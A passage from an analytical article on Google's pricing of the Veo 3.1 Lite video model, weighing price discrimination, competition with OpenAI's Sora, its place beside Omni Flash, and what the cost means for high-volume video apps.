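Nano Banana 2 Lite, an image model, is the closest parallel to Veo 3.1 Lite. It costs half as much as Nano Banana 2 and makes images in only one size, while Nano Banana 2 goes up to 4K. Google also describes its cheap models similarly, recommending Flash-Lite for "high-volume" tasks and Veo 3.1 Lite for "high-volume" applications. Veo 3.1 Lite therefore looks like part of a company-wide approach, which lends some support to Google's phrase about rounding out the family.

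For many text models, Google also charges different prices for the same model depending on how quickly customers need results. Priority processing costs 1.8 times the normal rate, and slower options, which Veo lacks, cost half the normal rate.

Google's "Lite" models won't necessarily keep getting cheaper, though. Google charged $0.30 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, $0.40 for version 2.5, $1.50 for version 3.1 and $2.50 for version 3.5. The newer models are more capable, but customers who want only the cheapest text now have to pay more. A business that budgets for five-cent video should allow for a similar increase.

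#### Why the pattern is not proof

Price discrimination means that prices differ by more than costs do. Google does not publish what its models cost to run, so it is unclear whether its Veo pricing fits that definition. A second of standard Veo 3.1 at 720p costs customers 35 cents more than a second of Lite. If it also costs Google 35 cents more to generate, the price difference only covers the extra expense. If it costs Google 5 cents more, the other 30 cents come from customers' willingness to pay.

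The missing features may also have technical explanations. Generating 4K takes more computing power, and Google may not have finished adapting video extension to a preview model. Figures for the computing time each tier uses, and sales figures showing whether customers moved between tiers after the price cut, would help separate technical reasons from commercial ones.

### Winning over Sora's developers

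The timing is the main reason to think Google was pursuing Sora's customers. Lite came out a week after OpenAI's announcement, and the price cut then brought Fast down to Sora 2's launch price, so developers could switch without paying more.

Google must have been working on Lite before OpenAI's news, because a week is hardly enough time to develop and test a video model, though it is enough to rewrite an announcement or change a price. Lite was also not only for developers, since Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* lists it as available in Flow and Google Workspace, among other places.

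The matching price may also be a coincidence, because Google seems to favor charging about $0.10 per second. It charged that for Omni Flash in June, which The Decoder noted matched the price of Veo 3.1 Fast. It also charged that for its interactive model Genie 4 in November, after OpenAI's scheduled date for closing the Sora API.

Losing a competitor normally makes it easier for a company to keep its prices high. The Decoder thought Sora's closure left Google with barely any Western competition in video, and attributed Google's advantage over OpenAI to greater resources, especially computing power. A price cut at that moment makes more sense as a bid for customers who were about to choose a new supplier, or as a response to the remaining Chinese companies. The Decoder had singled out Seedance 2.0 for its higher quality, though with copyright concerns.

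To show whether Sora influenced the April prices, Google would have to disclose when it decided on them. The number of Sora developers who moved to Veo would indicate only whether the prices attracted them. Those developers had little need to switch quickly, because OpenAI planned to keep its API open until September.

### A stopgap before Omni Flash

Google ended its announcement of Lite by telling developers to expect more news soon, and Omni Flash reached them three months after Lite. Google later named Omni as the replacement for all three Veo 3.1 tiers on the Gemini API. Someone looking only at the API could reasonably conclude that Google released Lite to keep developers interested until its next model was ready.

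However, Omni did not take over Lite's role. It has always cost more than Lite at 720p, even after the price cut Nangia announced in November. Customers who chose Lite for its low price had no equally cheap Google model to move to.

Flow is a more direct test, because there Google had to decide which models to keep alongside Omni. Google scheduled Veo 3.1 Fast, standard Veo 3.1 and Omni 1.1 for retirement on 5 December 2026, and told users to move to Omni 1.2 or Veo 3.1 Lite. Omni has replaced Fast and standard in Flow, while Lite, the cheapest Veo model, remains as the budget choice, at 10 credits for an eight-second clip compared with Omni's 24. Some Ultra subscribers can still use Lite for free at low priority, but Google now limits this to the "Ultra 20x" plan and to family plan managers.

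Lite could still be a stopgap until Google has a cheaper version of Omni, which may already exist. In September 2026, Google opened free video generation in Google Vids, its video-making app, to anyone with a personal or Workspace account. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids* that users could make these videos in 1080p. The model is named Omni 1.1 Flash in the article's summary but Omni 1.1 Flash-Lite in its main text.

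If the second name is right, Google already gives consumers a light version of Omni for free. Google's release notes up to 13 October list no such model for developers, and neither do the later entries that Releasebot copied. If Google released an Omni Flash-Lite on the API at around five cents per second and then removed Veo 3.1 Lite from Flow, that would be good evidence that Veo 3.1 Lite had been temporary. Until then, Google's actions in Flow are evidence against that.

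### A cheaper model or a better one

Some developers could fairly object that Google lowered prices when they needed a better model. For someone who rejects nine clips out of ten because hands melt or products change shape, a discount only makes the failed clips cheaper. Google's announcement offered these developers little because it left standard Veo 3.1 unchanged.

People who make only a few clips or images have good reason to think this way. When Google released Nano Banana 2 Lite, The Decoder's staff still mostly used Nano Banana Pro, which cost four times as much, because they found its images better and the model more reliable at following prompts. An editor who needs one good illustration pays about ten cents more to make it with Pro.

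AI Video Bootcamp quotes a reply to Google's announcement in which the account @AIpromptslab called $0.05 per second "the tipping point for scaling video pipelines". This is one person's opinion, with no sales figures to support it, but simple arithmetic shows how a small change in price can decide whether a high-volume product is possible.

Suppose an app charges $10 a month and lets each customer make 20 eight-second clips at 720p. Those clips cost $24 on Fast at its original price, $16 after the cut and $8 on Lite. Only Lite costs less than the subscription, and the remaining $2 has to cover all other expenses. Even with a better model, the app would lose money at Fast's price unless customers were willing to pay more or make fewer clips.

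TestingCatalog also reported that unnamed early users liked Lite for quick prototypes. Both kinds of developer have a use for prototypes, since even a studio that cares mostly about quality may want cheap drafts.
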